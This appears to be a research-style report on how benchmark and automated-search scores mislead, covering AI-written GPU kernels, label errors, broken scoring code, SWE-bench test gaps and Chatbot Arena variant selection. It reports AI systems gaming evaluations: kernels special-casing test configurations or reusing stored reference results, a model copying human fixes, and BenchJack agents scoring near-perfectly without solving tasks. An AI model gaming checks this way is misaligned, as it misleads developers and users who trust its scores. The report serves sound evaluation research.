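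The boundary between overfitting (mode A) and gaming (mode D) is not sharp. A language model, Claude Fable 5, assigned the modes using fixed rules and had to cite code or measurements for each decision. A second model regraded 21 cases without seeing the first grades and agreed on 15. In two of the disagreements, including the one over the multiplication routine, both graders described the same mechanism but one labeled it A and the other D. If both cases moved to D, nine failures would be gaming and five overfitting.

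Calling this "gaming" also doesn't imply that the models meant to deceive anyone. Programmers often write special code for common cases, and a user who only needs degree 2 gets an eightfold speedup. The kernel is a poor choice because the task was to write one that works well in general, which the score did not measure.

### Exact verification

For a mathematical construction, exact verification can eliminate the approximation. One task was to fit as many equal spheres as possible around a central sphere, with all of them touching it and none overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The search only had to reduce the overlaps to almost nothing, because a mathematical argument then showed that an exact arrangement exists.

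For another construction, one AI system wrote a proof and a second translated it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This worked only for a fairly simple case in three dimensions, and Georgiev and colleagues had to check the proofs for four and five dimensions by hand.

Exact verification also confirms only the statement someone chose to check. In a problem about sums and products of sets of numbers, AlphaEvolve found sets that slightly beat a known bound on how the results grow with set size. The sets were valid, but the researchers concluded that the advantage came from testing fairly small sets and would disappear in larger ones.

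For kernels, checking that the answers are exact is not enough. The cryptographic tasks compared every bit of the output but missed the error in Gemini's lookup proof because the faulty code never ran during the search. Answer checks for SAT solvers can also miss errors in code that does not run during the search. A kernel can also give correct answers while its measured time is misleading. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU kernels, lists kernels that did part of their work where the timer did not count it or reused stored results. Its harness uses random inputs and clears the processor's cache before each timed run.

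### Held-out configurations

A held-out configuration can reveal faults that the search never tested for, but the test has to measure speed as well as correctness. Eight of the nine kernels in mode A gave correct answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original, so a check of correctness alone would have passed them. The test also has to be free of faults in the harness. A new input shape would not have exposed Sakana's memory exploit if the harness still left PyTorch's answer in memory where the kernel could use it.

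Mode C arose because three task descriptions accidentally revealed the held-out configuration. Gallego reran those tasks with and without the revealing text. The special code appeared in four of the nine searches with the text, and in none of those four when they were rerun without it. The effect on performance is much less certain. On one task, GPT-5.5's held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68 without the text, which Gallego takes as evidence that the text had hidden a failure. But on the same task, Gemini's rose from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus went from a wrong answer to 2.29. Each figure comes from a single search, so luck could account for much of the difference.

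Keeping a test configuration secret doesn't help if the model can guess it. Cryptographic standards use only a few values for some parameters, and a kernel can have a separate path for each value. A problem size chosen from 100,000 possibilities is much harder to anticipate. Two of the held-out tests used grid sizes of 192 and 1,536, which aren't powers of two, and caught tuned kernels whose special code covered only power-of-two sizes. An unpredictable size offers less protection against mode D, in which the kernel doesn't check for particular values.

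A developer might instead add more configurations to the search. Gallego calculates how many it would take to guarantee that the winning score is close to the true value. Suppose the harness draws *N* configurations at random, each result lies in a range of width *B*, and the search receives *k* bits of feedback in total. There are at most 2^*k* possible sequences of feedback, so at most 2^(*k*+1) candidates could ever come up, whatever strategy the model follows. A standard inequality limits the chance that any one of them scores too high by *r* to exp(−2*Nr*²/*B*²). Adding up these chances shows that, with probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's score is too high by more than

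***r* = *B* × √{[(*k* + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)]/(2*N*)}**

With ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round and three configurations, *r* is 1.33*B* at 95% confidence. This exceeds the whole range, so the score provides no guarantee. Reducing *r* to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations, or about 67,000 if the search receives detailed timings, as it did in this study. The formula allows for the worst possible strategy, so a real search may need far fewer. Even so, a single test held out from the search takes much less work, provided the developer doesn't keep searching until a kernel passes it.

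### Inspecting implausible gains

Extreme gains are easy to check. A kernel that has to move 1.2 gigabytes through memory that carries 3 terabytes per second needs at least 0.4 milliseconds. If the harness reports 0.05 milliseconds, either the kernel skipped some of the work or the timer didn't measure all of it. SOL-ExecBench scores kernels against such hardware limits, which makes impossible speeds easier to spot than a comparison with PyTorch does. A speedup over PyTorch can be huge just because the PyTorch reference is slow, as with the diagonal matrices.

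The limit has to be right, though. In one of Gallego's tasks, a kernel could legitimately exceed the calculated limit by packing several small numbers into one multiplication.

Inspecting the code can help with less obvious cases. Gallego recommends a simple text search for code that checks configuration values, which would have flagged every kernel that did so explicitly. The search would also have flagged some good kernels, since in one task Opus wrote separate code for each configuration, tuned all of it equally well, and passed the held-out test. It would have missed the multiplication routine that ran out of storage, because that kernel contained no such check.

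Modest gains that don't hold up are the hardest to catch by inspection, because developers have no particular reason to look closer at them. One of GPT-5.5's kernels was 1.41 times as fast as the original during the search but 0.95 times as fast on the held-out configuration.

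## Test errors that changed which model came first

A public benchmark is also an outer loop across many companies. Developers submit models, a shared harness scores them, and readers take the top model on the leaderboard to be the best. Ganhotra (2026) observes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that AI labs promote new models with coding scores and that companies use the same scores to choose which tools to buy.

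When researchers repair an error in a benchmark, they can score the same models again and see whether the ranking changes. As in any outer loop, the ranking changes only if the error affects some models more than others, which the wrapper errors did in the comparison of SMAC with GGA++.

### Wrong labels

A label is the answer a benchmark records as correct. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so the researchers used trained models to flag examples where the prediction clearly disagreed with the label. Five online workers then judged each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest collections. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than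 three workers agreed with it.

On average across the test sets, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate was 0.15% for the handwritten digits in MNIST, about 6% for the photographs in ImageNet, and about 10% for the sketches in QuickDraw. These are low estimates. When experts reviewed a sample of ImageNet photographs that the model had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels, most often because the photograph showed two of the categories. Including these, the rate for ImageNet is closer to 20%.

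A model can score higher by reproducing such mistakes. Suppose the people who labelled the email company's messages always marked shop newsletters as spam, although customers had signed up for them. Of 1,000 test messages, 60 are newsletters with this wrong label. The same people labelled the training messages, and filter D learned to mark newsletters as spam too, while filter E mostly did not.

| | Filter D | Filter E |
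|---|---|---|
| Correct on the other 940 messages | 890 | 900 |
| Newsletters it calls spam, out of 60 | 50 | 15 |
| Score with the original labels | 94.0% | 91.5% |
| Score with corrected labels | 90.0% | 94.5% |

D matches 35 more of the wrong labels than E does, while E leads by 10 on everything else, so D scores higher. This is a flaw rather than noise, because a fresh test set from the same labellers would give the same result.

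Random slips would do much less harm. If labellers flip a share *e* of the labels at random, a filter with true accuracy *a* has an average score of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e* = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*a*

With 6% of labels flipped, every gap between two filters shrinks to 88% of its true size, but the better filter still has the higher expected score.

Northcutt and colleagues scored 34 pretrained networks on ImageNet before and after correcting the labels, and the ranking hardly changed. It changed much more when they looked only at the 1,428 photographs for which most workers had agreed on a different label. On these photographs, correcting the labels moved NASNet, a large network, from first to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first.

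These photographs make up only 2.9% of the usable test set, too few to affect the overall order. Northcutt and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if the test set contained more of them. ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels once such photographs made up about 9% of the test set. The two models tie at that point, so ResNet-18's lead in accuracy on these photographs must be about ten times ResNet-50's lead on the other 91%.

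The way the researchers found the errors may exaggerate this reversal. They used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet photographs, and the corrected label was the one this network had proposed and most workers had accepted. That favours networks with similar predictions, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did take the first two places on these photographs.

Northcutt and colleagues suggest two reasons why newer, larger networks matched the wrong labels so well. Large networks may be better at learning the labellers' habits during training. Researchers may also have chosen the designs and hyperparameters of newer networks by their accuracy on the flawed labels, which would have favoured networks that reproduced the mistakes. The study does not distinguish between these explanations. Its warning applies mainly to companies' own data, which usually contain more wrong labels than well-known benchmarks do.

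### Wrong scoring code

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked language models on several tests. One test, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 difficult problems at high-school and university level. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing the test's scoring code and re-scoring all 3,751 submitted models.

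Each model saw five worked examples and had to end its solution with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." The old grading code extracted the answer, converted it into a mathematical expression and compared it with the answer key. It could reject a correct answer at any of these steps.

| Step | Example of a correct answer | Result with the old code |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | A solution that ends "So it's 1/9" | No answer found |
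| Conversion | The equation 2*x* + 4*y* + *z* − 19 = 0 | Read as 0 |
| Comparison | 0.333333, where the key has 1/3 | Counted as different |

With the new code, Math-Verify, models solved an average of 61 more problems, a gain of 4.66 points, but the gains were very uneven. Scores for DeepSeek's models nearly tripled because the models usually put the final answer in a box, a common convention in mathematical typesetting that the old code couldn't read. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled.

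Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the mathematics ranking, and models derived from Qwen took almost all the places just below. As their scores rose, these models overtook others that had probably ranked higher partly because they copied the required sentence more faithfully. On the overall leaderboard, which combined mathematics with other tests, the first four places stayed the same, but some models climbed 200 places or more.

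Whether the old scores were wrong depends on what the test was for. Months earlier, a user had asked about one Qwen model's low mathematics score in *Possibility that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct evaluation was not recorded correctly*, a forum thread that SandInTheDunes started. The leaderboard's staff replied that the model did not follow the format of the examples. A developer whose software must read the answers automatically might reasonably count that as a failure. But people used the ranking to find the model best at mathematics, and for that purpose the format was irrelevant.

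The formatting error lowered the scores of whole families of models, including some of the strongest, so a weaker model came first. A rare bug that lowers only a few scores in a random search does little harm by comparison.

Errors that lower scores are also easier to discover, because developers have good reason to complain about them, while few would report a score that is too high. Hugging Face started investigating because the Qwen models scored far below their developers' published results. An earlier bug on the same leaderboard gave about 150 models much too low a score on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. The staff learned of that bug from users, according to their reply to Weyaxi in *About GSM8K Scores*.

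### Missing checks in coding tests

SWE-bench tests whether AI agents can fix real problems in open-source Python projects. The agent reads a description of the problem and writes a patch, a change to the project's code. SWE-bench then runs tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own fix. They wrote these tests to check one solution, so the tests can miss faults in a different one.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a plotting library. The task was to fit a curve to data with missing values, and the only test had values missing from both *x* and *y*. An IBM agent wrote a patch that removed the missing values from *x* and *y* separately and reported an error if their lengths then differed. The patch passed the test but failed when a value was missing from *x* alone.

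To find such gaps, they had GPT-4o write additional tests for each task. They ran these on the human fix and on every patch that had passed the original tests. If the results differed, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. They checked two versions of the benchmark. Lite has 300 tasks, and Verified has 500 that professional developers had already reviewed.

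UTBoost added new tests to SWE-bench and found 36 tasks whose original tests were inadequate, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. Of the patches that had passed these tasks, 28% were wrong in SWE-bench Lite and 16% in Verified. The paper also fixed the code that reads the test results, which had mistaken lines of description for test names, an error that affected more than half the tasks. Together, the new tests and the repaired code exposed 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as correct.

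The corrections changed 18 of 44 positions on the Lite leaderboard and 11 of 45 on Verified. Most of the agents that moved on Lite swapped places with a close neighbour.

| Leaderboard | Agent | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Amazon Q Developer | 55.0% | 53.6% |
| Verified | devlo | 54.2% | 53.6% |
| Lite | Globant Code Fixer | 48.3% | 46.3% |
| Lite | devlo | 47.3% | 46.0% |

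Amazon's agent had led devlo by four tasks on Verified, but it lost credit for seven patches and devlo for three, so the two tied for first place. Globant kept first place on Lite, but its lead shrank from three tasks to one. A score near 55% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so even without the errors, Amazon's original lead of 0.8 points was weak evidence that its agent was better.

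The corrected order may also be wrong. Yu and colleagues re-examined only patches that had passed, so they could take points away but not add points for correct patches that had failed. They also could not improve the tests for tasks that no agent had passed.

Some missing checks are much more serious than a weak test. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, which uses a coding agent to look for ways to get a high score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. They applied it to ten popular AI agent benchmarks covering programming, web browsing and other computer use. On nine of them, it reached nearly perfect scores without solving a single task. It reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or the whole benchmark. The most damaging were failures to isolate the agent from the scoring process, and scoring code that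 relied on results the agent could alter.

BenchJack's scores show what an agent could do, but the audit didn't measure how far real agents had exploited the flaws or how the rankings would change without them. Even limited exploitation could change a ranking. Suppose one agent solves 70% of the tasks and another solves 60%. The second agent ranks first if it exploits a flaw to pass more than a quarter of the tasks it can't solve. NIST, the US standards institute, similarly warned in 2025 that loopholes disadvantage models that respect the intent of the instructions.

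Wang and colleagues also had an AI agent repair the benchmarks. The repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits, but running BenchJack again turned up new ones. Only four benchmarks, which already had a sound basic design, became much harder to exploit. After three rounds of repair, fewer than 10% of tasks on those four were still exploitable, and two of them had no exploitable tasks left. Where the agent being tested and the scoring code run in the same environment, the developer has to separate them, because patching individual flaws leaves the agent other ways to interfere with scoring.

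### Answer keys near the ceiling

A few errors in the answer key matter little when models fail half the test, but a great deal when they fail almost none of it. Suppose that a share *e* of the keys are wrong, that a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly, and that its own mistakes never match a wrong key. The model then scores *a*(1 − *e*). With 5% of the keys wrong, the results are:

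| True accuracy | Score | Answers marked wrong | Share of those that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.3% | 9.8% | 49% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9% | 71% |

Most of the best model's apparent failures come from errors in the test. A weaker model can also gain points by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the answer key.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) had this problem with its 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. The researchers had at first marked Astra wrong on several more problems. They consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems and found that in each case the human solution contained a subtle error and Astra's answer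 was right.

Each problem is worth two points, so a few such errors could decide first place. Suppose three answer keys had stayed wrong and Astra had lost credit for those problems, leaving it with 46 answers marked correct. A rival that had solved 46 problems, including those three, would have only 43 marked correct, and Astra would stay ahead. But if the rival's 46 didn't include those three, and it had made the experts' mistakes on all of them, it would have 49 marked correct and take first place.

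The order of the top two is uncertain for other reasons too. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each setting, and without web access Astra and Opus tied at 46. Two of the prompts didn't specify which conventions to use, so they had to accept more than one answer.

How a developer looks for errors in the answer key can favour some models. If the developer rechecks only the questions that the leading model fails, they will miss any wrong answer in the key that matches the model's. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reduced this bias by inspecting every question on which at least one of several models disagreed with the key. They acknowledge that this still misses wrong answers in the key that all the models agree with.

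Researchers checked samples from fifteen older benchmarks that leading models had nearly mastered. On most of these, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong answer keys or badly written questions. In GSM8K, flawed questions were more common than the failures that developers of leading models reported, at about 5%. Cleaning the tests also exposed real weaknesses. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first one more than 85% of the time. Before the cleaning, developers could easily dismiss such mistakes as the result of bad questions.

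OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. About 82 of the tasks (59.4%), or 16% of the whole benchmark, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. If none of these could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

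Many of these tests rejected correct patches because they required details that the description never mentioned, such as the name of a new function. A model that had seen the project's later code in training might know the name anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning recalled a required setting from the software's release notes. The flaw therefore favored models that had seen the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in this conclusion, since a contaminated test can make its rivals look better. But OpenAI published examples of contamination in its own model as well as its competitors'.

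OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. The best pass rate had risen to 80.3%. By that estimate, a model that failed only about 20% of the tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete patch passes. Others can be passed only by meeting requirements that the description omits or contradicts. Passing either kind is poor evidence that one model is better than another.

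### Wrong rankings and wrong choices

A corrected leaderboard shows that the old order was wrong, but not that a developer kept or released the wrong model because of the error. Showing that would require knowing which candidates the developer had, that the flawed score decided between them, and that a rejected candidate was better. Leaderboards mostly compare finished products from different companies, so Amazon would not have released devlo's agent even if it had ranked above Amazon's own. A company's internal choices don't appear on the list unless it submits many variants of its own model.

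Before Hugging Face changed its scoring code, someone who chose a mathematics model from the top of the MATH-Hard rankings would probably have missed the best ones. It is unknown how many people chose a model this way.

According to Wang and colleagues, the developer of IQuest-Coder-V1 promoted it with a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the human fixes in the projects' recorded history. Without those answers, its score would have been around 61%. This doesn't show that the developer discarded a better version.

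Northcutt and colleagues suggest that researchers designed newer image networks around flawed labels. That would be a much larger case, but it remains a hypothesis. OpenAI states that benchmark results inform its decisions about safety and deployment, and that flawed benchmarks can misdirect research, but it does not describe a release decided by a flawed benchmark.

The automated searches are firmer evidence, because the score alone determines which program a search selects. Later tests showed that SMAC's faulty configurations of Glucose and Sakana's falsely fast kernel were each worse than an available alternative.

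Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset. That would help customers judge a ranking, but it would not reveal a developer's internal choices among candidate models. A developer could check those choices by keeping the rejected candidates and rescoring them whenever it repairs a test.

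## Choosing the best of many private variants for a leaderboard

Some companies submit many variants of a model to a leaderboard under code names and publish the score of only one. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a website where visitors compare language models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined how companies used this private testing and how much it could raise a published rating.

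### From votes to ratings

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and receives answers from two models. The visitor then votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad", and learns the models' names only after voting (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026).

A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a strength and chooses the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. On the site's scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

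**1/(1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))**

A model with a 100-point lead wins 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins 51.4%. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched directly, as long as they are linked through common opponents.

Singh and colleagues also derive the standard error of a rating. For a model with *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, it is about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

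### Twenty-seven variants from Meta

To find private variants, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4 in April. They attributed 10 to Google, 7 to Amazon and none to academic laboratories. They found 16 more from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that read images.

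These counts are based on the models' responses about their own identity, so some attributions may be wrong. The period also coincided with Meta's launch, which probably made Meta look unusual. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a competitor with its own models on the site.

The site did not require companies to publish every variant's score. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private scores, so they can't show that the model Meta published had the highest rating of the 27.

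Private testing also gives a company data, because the site sends visitors' prompts to the models. When Cohere went from testing one private variant to testing three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The prompts are useful for later tests because visitors repeat some of them; 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

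"The Leaderboard Illusion" tested the value of Chatbot Arena data by training one model on three mixtures containing different shares of it. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site. With 70% Arena data, it won 49.9%, while its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. A language model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about human votes.

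### How much the best of N gains

Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes the best. The variants' true ratings were spread around an average of 1,200. With 20 variants, the highest rating was about 50 points above what a single submission would get. A summary in the same paper gives a gain of 100 points from only 10 variants, which would require the true ratings to be much more spread out.

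The size of the gain depends heavily on that assumed spread. If the variants' true ratings have standard deviation *t* and the noise has standard deviation *s*, the best of *N* variants scores above the average by √(*t*² + *s*²) times the expected maximum of *N* standard normal draws, which is about 2.0 for 27 variants. By the shrinkage formula, a share *s*²/(*t*² + *s*²) of the gain is noise, and the rest would persist if the site collected new votes.

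| Votes per variant | Gain from 27 identical variants | Gain if true ratings vary by 20 points | Part due to noise | Part that persists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 46 | 11 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 13 | 42 | 4 | 38 |
| 30,000 | 4 | 40 | 0.4 | 40 |

Singh and colleagues assume the 20-point spread as an example. They describe the whole gain as bias, but when variants differ this much, most of the gain reflects a real difference in how often voters prefer them. A company that publishes the best-scoring variant has therefore found a model that will keep its high rating. Its advantage over a company that submits only once is still unfair, because the second company might have had an equally good variant that it never tested.

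They also tested the effect on the live site in March 2025 by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling the operators. The copies received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. The 95% intervals were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. A company could gain that much just by submitting a model twice and withdrawing the lower score.

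They then submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring version, but a single pair is weak evidence about how large such differences usually are.

### Length, style and Llama 4 Maverick

The part of the gain that persists may come from answers that voters prefer because they are longer or better laid out, even if they are no more accurate. Suppose voters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. A model that always writes the longer answer would then gain 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 points. For a developer who wants accurate answers, this preference is an evaluation flaw, and collecting more votes would measure it more precisely without removing it.

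If half the variance in the variants' true ratings came from style and half from quality, style would contribute 19 of the 38 persistent points in the example with 3,000 votes, while noise would contribute only 4 points.

LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, introduced a correction for style that controls for the length of each answer and its numbers of headings, bold phrases and list items. The method adds the differences in these features to the Bradley–Terry model, so the fit can attribute some wins to style instead of strength. In the example above, it would assign the 70 points to length. It corrects only for the features it includes, so it would miss a flattering tone. It may also overcorrect if longer answers really are more complete.

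Llama 4 Maverick shows how far a customized model's rating can differ from the released model's. Meta announced the model in April 2025 and advertised a rating of 1,417, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not to the model that Meta had released for download. The released model ranked 32nd once the site had tested it, according to an April 12 update to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

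The operators published more than 2,000 of the battles for review. In a statement that Willison reproduced, they said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta had also included "Experimental" in the model's name.

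The Decoder notes that many models' ratings were nearly equal, so a fall of 30 places somewhat exaggerates the difference. The released model also did respectably on conventional tests. In *Llama 4 Maverick*, Epoch AI ranks it 15th of the 101 models tracked at its release on an index of benchmark results.

The two Mavericks were different models, so their ratings give little evidence of how much Meta gained from noise. They also don't separate the effect of choosing among 27 variants from the effect of training a model to please voters. But a company that selects by votes would tend to keep a variant trained this way, and the same public would rate it highly again in new votes.

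### The operators' reply

Arena replied that the simulated gains were unrelated to the actual site, because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of ratings arbitrarily. It calculated that testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in. The noise formula gives a close figure, 14 points, for 50 identical variants. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 for that case because they used the upper bound √(2 ln *N*) instead of the expected maximum.

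The two sides thus roughly agree about the part of the gain that comes from noise, but disagree about the rest. Arena argued that any larger boost must come from "substantial model improvements" and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This argument holds if the goal is to satisfy voters' preferences, but it is less convincing for someone who uses the rating to judge accuracy, since a variant can also win because of its style.

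Arena rejected several other criticisms too. It said it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any company could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also argued that the two ratings for Aya-Vision-8B did not show that the site was unreliable, because their intervals overlapped. This last point is correct, but a company that keeps the better of two scores benefits from this kind of ordinary noise.

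Whether the advantage disappears depends on what Arena does with the old votes. If a model gained 11 points from luck in its first 3,000 votes and Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the same fit, about 6.6 of those points remain. If only new votes count, the advantage disappears at once. Arena has sometimes done this. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards in July 2026 using only votes from July 1 onwards, but it gave no reason.

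### Private testing in 2026

Companies can still test several private variants. The rules appear in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on April 30, 2026. They differ from what Singh and colleagues had recommended:

| Recommendation from 2025 | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all private variants | Arena sends the results privately to the company, which can withdraw a variant |
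| Set a public limit, such as three variants at a time | No fixed limit, as long as Arena has capacity |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

As a safeguard, Arena now marks a released model's score as preliminary if it tested the model anonymously, until the model has enough votes from after the release. In its reply, Arena had promised this label only for companies that tested more than 10 models in parallel, and had said it would require 2,000 new votes. The current rule is broader, but it no longer specifies how many votes are enough.

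Another rule addresses the problem that Maverick exposed. If Arena lists a model before its release, the developer must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model, and Arena removes the model if the released version differs. *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, an undated version of Arena's policy, keeps these rules and requires models to be available worldwide.

In a new type of battle, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation. Arena also began correcting for these two biases in May 2026. It now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's position, according to Arena's announcement.

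This range matters because the leading models have similar scores. In early September 2026, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1,507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1,505 (±4). The top ten were within about 15 points of each other. Choosing the best of 27 identical variants with 3,000 votes each could add 13 points by luck, enough to move a model most of the way from tenth place to first. With 27,000 votes each, as Fable had, luck would add only about 4 points.

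Arena now also has a commercial interest in testing models for companies. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue eight months after launch, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. The companies Arena ranks are among the buyers, though that doesn't show that it favours its customers.

### Why reused tests often hold up

Researchers have reused some test sets for years with much less damage than these examples might suggest. Kaggle's data-science contests provide a good check, because participants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on one part of the test data before Kaggle ranks their final entries on another part. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. The clearest exceptions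 tended to involve small test sets or parts drawn from different distributions.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, published the same year, Recht and colleagues made new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the models stayed in nearly the same order, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to more than one point on the new ones. If researchers had mainly been fitting the old test sets, the newest models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy probably dropped because the new images were slightly harder.

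The size of the test explains much of this. Researchers usually score ImageNet models on 50,000 images, so an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 0.19 points. The best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would gain only about 0.6 points from luck.

Similar models share errors, which reduces the gain further. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of 0.8, only a fifth of the error variance can affect which model scores highest. This multiplies the expected gain by √0.2, reducing it to about 0.3 points.

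In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how large a lead must be to remain convincing if a company secretly tried a given number of variants. In their examples, 27 related variants require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

Similarity can be misleading, however. In one family of models, the correlation was 0.90 over all questions pooled but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking. That score was the average of two tests. The smaller test, with 1,319 mathematics problems, contributed 91% of the score's variance because the models differed much more on those problems than on the other test's 14,042 questions.

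*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that luck can decide close rankings even if nobody tests private variants. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and only three leads passed an ordinary statistical test. One of those leads would no longer be convincing if the company had tried three or more variants.

Neither the Kaggle results nor the new ImageNet test rules out shared flaws. Kaggle's final scores come from the same labelling process and scoring code as the earlier ones. Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's original procedure, so any labelling habit in it could affect both tests.

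### Reporting only clear improvements

Contestants can inflate their scores much more if they use exact scores to design their next entries. Blum and Hardt demonstrated this in *The Ladder*, a 2015 paper on machine-learning competitions. Suppose a test has 4,000 yes-or-no questions and a contestant submits 400 sets of random answers. The best set would score about 52%. But if the contestant took the majority answer to each question from the roughly 200 sets that scored above 50%, the combined answers would score about 57%. They would still be right only half the time on new questions.

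Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, reveals less. It remembers the best score it has shown so far. If a new entry beats that score by more than a chosen step, the Ladder shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it shows the old one again. With a step of one percentage point, a contest might go like this:

| Entry | Actual score | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.2% | 90% |
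| 2 | 90.8% | 90% |
| 3 | 89.1% | 90% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 91% |
| 5 | 91.9% | 91% |

The contestant can't see that the second entry did better than the third. In the random-guessing attack, the displayed score would probably change only two or three times in 400 entries, so the contestant couldn't tell which sets to keep.

For *k* entries and *n* test questions, Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the best displayed score is at most on the order of (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). Because *k* appears only inside the logarithm, even a very large number of entries raises this bound only slightly. With exact scores, an attack like the one above can produce an error that grows as √(*k*/*n*). They also give a version that sets the step automatically from the differences between an entry's results and those of the previous best entry.

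On Chatbot Arena, a Ladder with a 20-point step would hide most differences between near-identical variants. A company with 27 of them could no longer pick the luckiest, but it would also have more trouble identifying one that was really 10 points better. A 70-point gain from writing longer answers would still show up, because it is much larger than the step.

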